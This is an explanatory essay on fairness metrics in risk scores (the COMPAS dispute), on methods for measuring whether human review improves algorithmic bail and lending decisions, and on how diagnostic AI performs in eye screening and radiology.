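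Equal PPV is called predictive parity. It differs slightly from calibration, which has to hold at every score, because it concerns everyone above a threshold taken together. With only two scores, "high" and "low", equal calibration guarantees predictive parity. With ten scores, it doesn't, because one group may have more people at 10 and the other more at 7.

Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a score is wrong about anyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that even an algorithm that captures everyone's risk accurately should be expected to have unequal error rates if risk is distributed differently in the two groups.

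### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and is now called Equivant, denied this. Both used data on the same people in Broward County, Florida, which used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters used a public records request to get the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people. They kept only the people the county had scored before trial and matched those people to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated everyone who scored above 4 (medium or high) as flagged.

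| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. It had also missed white defendants who were arrested again far more often than Black defendants who were.

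In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. Its case rested on the positive predictive value, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who were arrested again. By ProPublica's own counts, this was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge who saw such a score could expect roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. If the chances had differed much, a judge would have had a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

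Both sets of figures are correct. Putting the PPV, the false negative rate and the base rate for each group into Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 45% and 23%, the same rates ProPublica reported.

The gap in false positive rates was proportionally wider when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, instead of using the lower threshold that some critics thought was too low. The rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Differences in criminal record don't explain all of the gap. Chouldechova compared people with no new arrest, adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and found that the odds of a flag were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

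More seriously, the dataset included too many people with a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that fixing this lowered the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also lowers the positive predictive values, so the 63% and 59% are too high. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

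### What the proofs settled

Chouldechova's identity shows that if base rates differ, an imperfect score with equal PPV can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores with any number of levels. They set three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
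2. People who have the event get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have the event get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof also applies to human estimates, so replacing COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk wouldn't have resolved the conflict in Broward County.

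But the proofs don't show that the gap in false positive rates had to be as large as 45% against 23%. Chouldechova calculates that if the county held PPV at 59% for both groups and lowered the Black false positive rate to the white one, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. If the county let PPV differ slightly between the groups, it could narrow the gaps in both error rates.

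One way to equalise false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. They prove that a single threshold gives the best balance between crime prevented and the burden of detention, so equalising false positive rates generally makes that balance worse. They found that it can be much worse in the Broward data. Yet a single threshold can produce stark racial disparities.

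*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that equal false positive rates don't measure fairness, because thresholds should reflect what is at stake for people and equalising the rates would move them for a different reason. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, takes a middle position, that error rates are a useful diagnostic but shouldn't be a constraint. This seems right for COMPAS, where the gap in error rates doesn't prove that the score is biased but is a good reason to ask why the base rates differ.

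Part of the answer may be policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face arrest at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. Suppose police in Broward were quicker to arrest Black residents. A Black and a white defendant with the same chance of a new arrest would then have different chances of committing a new crime, and the Black defendant's would be lower. Northpointe's figures could be perfectly equal and still hide this. (A health-care score that predicted spending as a stand-in for illness had a similar flaw.)

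ProPublica found that COMPAS's separate score for violent crime also had unequal false positive rates, 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones, even though arrests for violence are probably less distorted than other arrests. Only about a fifth of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

Narayanan also asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Anyone who uses the threshold formula for bail assumes that the state may jail someone for what he might do, as long as the expected benefit is large enough. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to weigh mistaken detentions against mistaken releases, and no proof about error rates will change their mind.

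### What a score says about one person

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the procedure can't distinguish between people with the same recorded features, however different they are in other ways. A defendant's 30% score doesn't show whether he resembles the 30 people in 100 for whom the predicted event occurs or the 70 for whom it doesn't. A judge may know something that helps, for example that the defendant has just moved in with his sister, who will drive him to court.

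A score also depends on what the designers chose to record. Suppose half the loan applicants in a neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at the neighbourhood gives all of them a score of 20%. That score is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of them will default. But at the 17% threshold from Elkan's figures, the bank refuses everyone, including the half with a 5% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans based on neighbourhood, and conclude that calibration is only a weak guarantee of fairness.

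In Broward County, ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who took "high" to mean the same thing for women and men therefore overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

What one person goes on to do can't show whether their risk score was right. ProPublica's 2016 story *Machine Bias* contrasts Borden, whom COMPAS rated high risk and who had no new charges, with Prater, whom it rated low risk and who went to prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics. Both outcomes are compatible with a well-calibrated score. If a rating means a 60% risk of a new arrest, about four in ten people who get it won't be arrested again. Checking that figure takes hundreds of cases.

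Such estimates are imprecise about individuals, and some critics argue that they are too imprecise to justify jailing anyone. But a judge without a score also has to generalise from other defendants she has seen, and she can't say how often she is wrong. The objection is strongest where the score alone determines the outcome, because nobody then looks for the facts it left out.

### One wrong answer

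An error in a single input can change the outcome for someone near a threshold. Suppose a clerk confuses two similar names and puts another man's missed court date, for a criminal traffic violation, on the record of the Kentucky man with 13 points. The error raises his score to 14, so the judge hears that he is high-risk, and the duty to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants no longer applies to him. The same error would not change the risk category of a man with 8 points.

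Errors in matching people to their criminal records are fairly common. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and when it checked 400 cases at random, it found errors in 15 (3.75%). ProPublica's errors didn't affect anyone's score, but a court that relies on names and birth dates could make the same kind of error.

If an answer used to calculate a score is wrong, the mistake takes effect in a determinative system unless the affected person finds it. A judge using an advisory system might catch it, but only if she can see the answers. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied partly on his ability to dispute the facts used to produce his score, but that ability is of little use to a defendant who doesn't know what those facts were.

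A court with limited time could start by checking the records of people just above the threshold, where correcting one answer is most likely to keep someone out of jail. It could also tell the judge how close each person is to the threshold and why. Saying "high, by one point, because of a missed traffic court date in 2009" takes only a few seconds longer than saying "high", and it may let the defendant explain that he wasn't living in Kentucky that year.

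## How to measure what human review adds

A lender or court that has someone check an algorithm's recommendations usually hopes that person will catch mistakes. Testing this requires comparing the decisions made by the human alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together. Many evaluations leave out the algorithm alone, so human review can look helpful even when the algorithm would have done better without it.

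### When overrides help

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers override 100 of the 1,000, correcting 40 errors and introducing 60 new ones. The final decisions contain 200 − 40 + 60 = 220 errors, 20 more than without review.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. Reviewers who overrode 100 recommendations at random would be right about 20 times. These reviewers were right twice as often, but they still made the decisions worse overall.

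Now suppose the same reviewers would have made 260 errors without the algorithm.

| Arrangement | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 260 |
| Algorithm alone | 200 |
| Reviewers with the algorithm | 220 |

A hospital that compared its doctors with and without the software would correctly report 40 fewer errors with it, but would miss that the doctors had added 20 errors to the software's own. If the law requires a judge to decide, the algorithm alone isn't an option, and the court mainly needs to know whether the recommendation helps the judge. A lender that can legally automate its approvals needs error figures for its staff alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

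When one kind of error is worse than the other, the share of overrides that must be right depends on their direction. In the county that treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, a judge who jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing prevents a false negative if she is right and causes a false positive if she is wrong. These overrides help if more than 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, are right, which is also the county's threshold for jailing someone. Overrides that release someone the algorithm would have jailed help only if more than 80% are right.

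| All 100 overrides go from | Cost the 40 right ones save | Cost the 60 wrong ones add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to jail | 40 × 4 = 160 | 60 × 1 = 60 | 100 better |
| Jail to release | 40 × 1 = 40 | 60 × 4 = 240 | 200 worse |

The first row counts as a gain even though 60 people went to jail who would have had no new arrest.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The example so far works only if someone knows which overrides were right. Because of selective labels, a bail court can check the overrides that released someone but not those that detained someone.

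*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may see information that the algorithm lacks. Jailed defendants might therefore have behaved differently, if released, from the released defendants with the same score. If a judge jailed one man because he had threatened a witness, the behaviour of a released man with the same score is poor evidence of what the jailed man would have done.

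Estimates that assume nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released don't tell us much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They calculated the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, first supposing that no jailed defendant would have missed court or been arrested again, and then that all of them would have. The share could be anything from 0% to 98%.

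### Randomising what the judge sees

One solution is to choose at random whether the judge sees the recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use this approach with a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered cases as they came in. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. For odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout but still had the police affidavit and whatever the lawyers said.

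Suppose a court runs a trial like this with 1,000 defendants in each group. Let N be the number in each group who would not be arrested again if the judge released everyone. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups because the court assigned defendants at random.

| | Judge alone | Judge with recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new arrest (false negatives) | 180 | 190 |
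| Released, no new arrest | 520 | 550 |
| Jailed | 300 | 260 |
| Jailed, would have had no new arrest (false positives) | N − 520 | N − 550 |

The last row can be calculated because the judge either released or jailed each of the N people. The difference in false positives is (N − 550) − (N − 520) = −30, so N cancels out. The recommendation led to 30 fewer false positives and 10 more false negatives, or 20 fewer errors overall. The totals are still unknown, and the judge alone could have made anywhere from 210 to 470 errors.

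The same method works when one kind of error is worse than the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1 and a false positive a weight of ℓ. The change in the weighted total of errors is then the change in false negatives minus ℓ times the change in correct releases. With equal weights, this is 10 − 30 = −20. If a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, ℓ is 0.25 and the result is 10 − 7.5 = +2.5, so showing the recommendation does slightly more harm than good.

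With figures like these, a trial would need about 23,000 defendants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 errors in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level. In the interim data from Dane County, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's accuracy, but those data cover only 1,891 cases, so it could still have made the judge modestly more or less accurate.

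The cancellation also depends on how the court runs the trial. Every case must have a chance of landing in either group, and nothing about the case can influence which. The recommendation must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This fails if the judge tells him that a computer rates him high risk and the warning scares him into coming to court. What the judge sees in one case also mustn't change how she decides another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first case to make this more plausible, but a judge who sees the scores in half her cases may learn which traits lead to good scores and apply that to the rest. The recommendation's effect would then look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate how judges' habits could shift the estimated effect.

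The method also uses a narrow definition of a correct decision, which depends only on what the defendant would do if released without cash bail. Requiring cash bail from someone who would miss court either way counts as correct, even though the bail achieves nothing.

### Why the algorithm alone is harder to judge

The trial has no group in which the algorithm decides alone, but researchers can still work out what it would have recommended in each case and compare that with the judge's decision. When the two agree, neither does better than the other. When they disagree, researchers can see what people did after the judge released them, but not what the people the judge jailed would have done if released.

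Suppose that in the judge-alone group, the algorithm would have jailed 200 people whom the judge released. Of these, 60 had a new arrest and 140 did not, so the algorithm would have made 80 more errors than the judge on these cases. It would also have released 90 people whom the judge jailed. Over all 290 cases, the algorithm would have made 10 fewer errors than the judge if none of those 90 would have had a new arrest, and 170 more if all of them would have. We can't tell from the data where in that range the true difference falls.

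If the judge had jailed only 50 such people, the algorithm would have made between 30 and 130 more errors than the judge, so the judge would be better whatever those 50 would have done if released. A narrow enough range can therefore show which makes fewer errors. The group whose judges saw the recommendation can narrow the range further, because those judges may have released some similar defendants. In Dane County, the range was narrow enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to conclude that the algorithm alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did.

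### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Without a randomised trial, Angelova and colleagues relied on the shifts of 62 judges at a court that was open around the clock. Which judge a defendant got depended largely on when police arrested him. Among people arrested at the same time and place, it was more or less chance whether they got a strict judge or a lenient one.

The algorithm would release everyone with a score below some cut-off. To estimate how this group would behave if all of them were released, the researchers compare judges who release different shares of it. For example, one judge might release 80% of the group, and 16% of those she releases might miss court or be arrested again. A second judge might release 90%, of whom 18% do so, and a third 95%, of whom 19% do so. A line through these points reaches 20% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimate for the algorithm is 20%.

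The researchers repeat this for many cut-offs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off where both would release the same share of defendants. This separates a judge's skill at predicting risk from her leniency. If she overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, the defendants she releases will have the same rate of missed court dates and new arrests as those the algorithm would release at that cut-off. If the rate is higher among her defendants, she is worse than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

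The approach works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random and the line continues on the same path up to 100%. Extending the line is safest when some judges already release almost everyone in the group. The approach also assumes that judges care only about the outcomes the researchers count, which was the single aim the law in this city gave them. Where the law allows other aims, a judge who accepted more risk to keep a man at home with his sick mother would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues don't have to assume that strict judges jail everyone a lenient judge would, which would imply that all the judges are equally skilled.

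They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. This differs sharply from the result in Dane County, where the judge did better than the algorithm, but the courts used different instruments and the Dane County study covered far fewer judges. A lender could use the same approach if it assigned applications to loan officers in rotation, although it would have to define the outcome it wants the officers to avoid.

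### What laboratory experiments show

In a laboratory, researchers usually know the right answer in every case and can test all three arrangements directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

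| Human with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the human was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
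| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse in decision tasks than in creation tasks. Decision tasks ask people to choose from a fixed set of options, as in bail or lending, while creation tasks ask for something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 results and could be chance.

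Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with a study that used the same design for several tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. At identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, human review adds least where the algorithm's advantage is largest, which is often where a company has the best reason to use an algorithm.

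The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which have almost no overlap with the earlier studies. People did better with AI than alone (g = +0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone. Individual figures may contain mistakes, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

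Neither average is a good forecast for a specific hospital or court, because results varied widely between experiments. *AutoAnalysis* also excluded simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about a points table like Kentucky's.

### Trusting the algorithm too much or too little

The reviewers in the first example left 160 of the algorithm's 200 errors in place, which looks like automation bias. They also overturned 60 of its 800 sound recommendations. That looks like algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. Neither number alone is proof of either tendency. For example, the 160 errors may have been ones that no reviewer would have caught.

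Testing for automation bias requires a control group that decides the same cases without seeing the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 200 cases. If reviewers in the control group get 100 of them right and reviewers who see the recommendations get only 40 right, the recommendations caused 60 additional mistakes.

Research on face recognition shows why the control group matters. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that reviewers caught fewer of an algorithm's false matches when it ran at higher security settings, which make it stricter about what counts as a match. This may be automation bias, with reviewers trusting the stricter system more. But the false matches that remain at a strict setting are probably between people who look very alike, whom anyone would struggle to tell apart. Either way, a reviewer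 is less likely at these settings to notice when police wrongly match someone to a suspect.

The evidence that recommendations change decisions is stronger than the evidence that they cause mistakes. Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge. Some of those decisions may well have been improvements.

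An experiment on lie detection shows the opposite problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw predictions from a model that was about 90% accurate. They could have matched it by always agreeing, but they were right only 76% of the time. In 1,000 judgments, their wrong overrides would outnumber their right ones by about 140. As the title suggests, people were reluctant to accept a confident prediction that someone was lying. Some of this reluctance may come from a belief that a false accusation is worse than a missed lie. A person who believes this should sometimes reject a prediction that is probably correct, even though doing so tends to lower their accuracy score.

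If people rarely change their answers after seeing an algorithm's advice, it is harder to tell why. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study of risk scores in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. They may have distrusted the advice or already agreed with it.

### Ways to improve review

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explaining a recommendation nor showing the algorithm's confidence level made a significant difference on average, though both might be expected to help reviewers spot bad recommendations.

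Explanations may work only if people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers. Participants who got explanations but no feedback on outcomes did clearly worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Those who got both did somewhat better (g = +0.30), although the true effect could be zero. This is weak evidence for feedback, because only 10 of the papers provided any and none randomised it. But it is a good reason not to conclude that explanations are useless, since the typical experiment lasted one session and never told people how they had done.

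Useful feedback is hard to get in bail and lending because of selective labels and because a default can take years. The planted files that a lender can use to test its staff would also help with this, because the lender knows the right answer and can tell staff the same day.

Another approach is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation, so it can't influence how they read the file. This takes longer, and reviewers may cling to their first answer, which could replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. A lender could test for this by randomising which applications staff decide before seeing the recommendation. Even if final decisions don't improve, the lender gets a record of what its staff would have decided alone, which it can compare with the recommendation and the final decision on the same file.

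Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. A court could also show judges recommendations only in the cases where they help. For Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the best simple rule for choosing those cases would show recommendations only for defendants with many risk factors, and would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

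## Diagnosis: software that assists a clinician and software that diagnoses alone

Researchers can test diagnostic software more directly than bail algorithms because they can examine every patient, whatever the software's result, and find out who has the disease. This avoids the problem of selective labels.

### One patient, four photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as guidelines recommend. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, lets a family doctor's office do the screening. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised for use without a clinician to interpret the result, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin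 and colleagues, 2018).

Suppose a 59-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes visits her family doctor. She sees well, and nobody has ever diagnosed her with retinopathy. (She is hypothetical, but the first three steps follow the trial's protocol.)

1. A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. In the trial, these operators had four hours of training and had never photographed eyes before.
2. The software checks the quality of the photographs within seconds. If they aren't good enough, the operator tries again, up to three times in all. After that, eye drops widen the woman's pupils and the operator gets three more attempts. About 24% of trial participants needed the drops.
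3. A second algorithm looks for signs of damage, such as small bleeds, and combines them into one of two results: it has detected more than mild disease, or it hasn't.
4. If the result is "detected", the office refers her to an eye specialist, who examines her before treating anything. If it is "not detected", she goes home and should come back in a year.

The software alone decides for patients with a "not detected" result, because no clinician looks at their photographs. A "detected" result leads to a referral to a specialist, who decides on treatment and can catch false positives. False negatives may go unnoticed until the next screening.

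### Missed cases and needless referrals

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care sites in 2017. Everyone was also supposed to have a second, more detailed set of images taken by an expert photographer. Specialist readers in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the software's results. Both the software's result and the specialists' grade were available for 819 people.

| | More than mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
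|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect disease | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The specificity is slightly higher than the value calculated from the table because they adjusted it to account for recruiting extra high-risk patients partway through the study.

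Neither figure tells a clinic how many mistakes to expect, because that also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. If *p* is the prevalence, then in every 1,000 patients:

missed cases = 1,000 × *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

needless referrals = 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The trial recruited 500 of the people in the analysis in the ordinary way, and 97 of them (about 19%) had more than mild disease. The table uses a rate of 20%, and also 5% for a clinic with healthier patients.

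| In 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Have more than mild disease | 200 | 50 |
| Disease detected | 174 | 44 |
| Disease missed | 26 | 6 |
| Needless referrals | 74 | 88 |
| Share of referrals who have the disease | 70% | 33% |

At the healthier clinic, two out of three referrals are needless. A patient referred needlessly has to make an extra trip and probably worries, but she shouldn't get needless treatment, because a specialist examines her first. A missed case usually means a delay of at least a year. The software flagged 37 of the 38 most urgent cases, people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight.

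A "not detected" result also doesn't mean the eyes are healthy. The software looks only for diabetic eye disease, and it didn't flag 6 of the 11 people with a feature of the optic nerve that can indicate glaucoma. An eye specialist might have noticed this feature, so a patient who treats the screening as a full eye exam could be worse off.

IDx paid for the trial, although an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results. Another 40 people had no grade from the specialist readers. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

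The software also couldn't produce a result for 33 people because their photographs weren't good enough, and 10 of them had the disease. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that both sensitivity and specificity fell when the calculation included patients without a usable photograph. A clinic should refer these patients to a specialist instead of assuming they don't have the disease.

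### Whether patients get examined and treated

The main argument for autonomous screening is that an imperfect exam is better than none. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested this with 164 people aged 8 to 21. They randomly assigned participants to have the AI exam during a diabetes appointment or to get a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the exam mattered.

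All 81 people in the AI group had the exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The software detected disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) then saw a specialist. The trial was fairly small, and the FDA had not cleared the software for people this young.

Wolf and colleagues compare the 64% with the 22% in the referral group, which overstates the benefit. The 64% comes from patients who had just heard that they might have an eye disease, while the referral group had only heard that they should get a routine check. A retina specialist's review of the images put the software's specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms.

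Follow-up matters as much as accuracy. Take the 1,000 patients at 20% prevalence again, and suppose that specialists miss nothing.

| | Patients with the disease who reach a specialist |
|---|---|
| Referral, and 22% go | 44 |
| Referral, and 50% go | 100 |
| Referral, and 70% go | 140 |
| Software flags 174, and 64% of them go | 111 |

The break-even point is 0.872 × 0.64, or about 56%. If more than 56% of patients already see a specialist, replacing those visits with software would get fewer people with the disease to someone who can treat it. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors detected, on average, between 33% and 73% of cases. But a specialist will probably look harder at someone the software has flagged and so miss fewer of those cases, which means the true break-even point may well be above 56%.

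Patients seem more likely to attend a referral appointment if they get the AI's result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of people who got an immediate AI result went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images. The difference was barely statistically significant.

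A family doctor can hardly be expected to catch a disease that the software misses, since she may not know how to read a retinal photograph. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract instead of leaving it with clinicians, but calls this exceptional. A clinic that buys a different system may not get the same clause. The clause also doesn't make it easier for a patient who has lost her sight to prove that an earlier referral would have saved it.

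### Why accurate advice may not help

Radiologists mostly use AI as an adviser. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, partly because the radiologists gave them less weight than their accuracy deserved, an error called automation neglect.

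Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is a 25% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 3. The software has picked up a faint sign that she missed, and its result should multiply the odds by 6. That makes them 6 to 3, or a probability of 67%. A simple way to model neglect is to raise the multiplier to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

new odds = old odds × multiplier^*w*

If *w* is 0.5, the multiplier falls from 6 to about 2.4, and the probability rises only to 45%. If she treats only patients at 50% or above, she won't treat this one, even though the software was right and she gave it some weight.

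She can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose her 25% estimate already accounts for a shadow on the X-ray that tripled the odds of pneumonia, and the software flags the same shadow. She has learned nothing new and should stay at 25%. If she triples the odds again, she reaches 50% and treats a patient who probably doesn't have it.

To avoid both mistakes, the clinician needs to know whether the software is responding to something she has already considered. She can't learn this from a probability alone, however accurate it is, but she might from a mark on the image, because she can check whether she had already looked there.

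But marks can also affect where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. They were less likely to look at the cancers, and looked for less time when they did. Doctors who never look at a tumour have no evidence of their own to weigh against the software's, which may explain how doctors can give good advice too little weight and still follow bad advice.

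The overall harm depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it missed 10 in every 100, a fall of 32 percentage points in the detection rate for those 10 would mean about three more missed cancers. Correct prompts on the other 90 could easily make up for that. But for the women whose cancers the software missed, the second check would have been much weaker than it seemed.

### What happens when radiologists use AI every day

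*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

The radiologists agreed with the software on 84% of the scans where it found a clot and 97% of the scans where it found none. They diagnosed a clot in the other 3% of scans where it found none. If they were right about even some of these, they caught dangerous clots that the software alone would have missed.

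Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Meanwhile, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which makes the second explanation more worrying. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all, so a patient's diagnosis may depend partly on which radiologist reads the scan.

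Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient deaths. This is reassuring, but death is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy. Death rates wouldn't show, for example, how many people took blood thinners for a clot they didn't have. The hospital could learn more by having independent experts reread a random sample of the scans where the radiologist and the software agreed.

### One reader or two

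European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two. It also advised on the diagnosis, but radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms receiving each score.

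| Score | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One radiologist read it |
| 8 or 9 | One radiologist read it, with marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two radiologists read it, with marks |
| Riskiest 1% | The same, but with instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm |

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they chose to display them, which they were instructed to do only at the end of the reading. This should have made them search the image themselves first, although knowing that a mammogram had scored 2 may still have made them search less carefully.

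The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the most important result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The counts in the table come from Hernström and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

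| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

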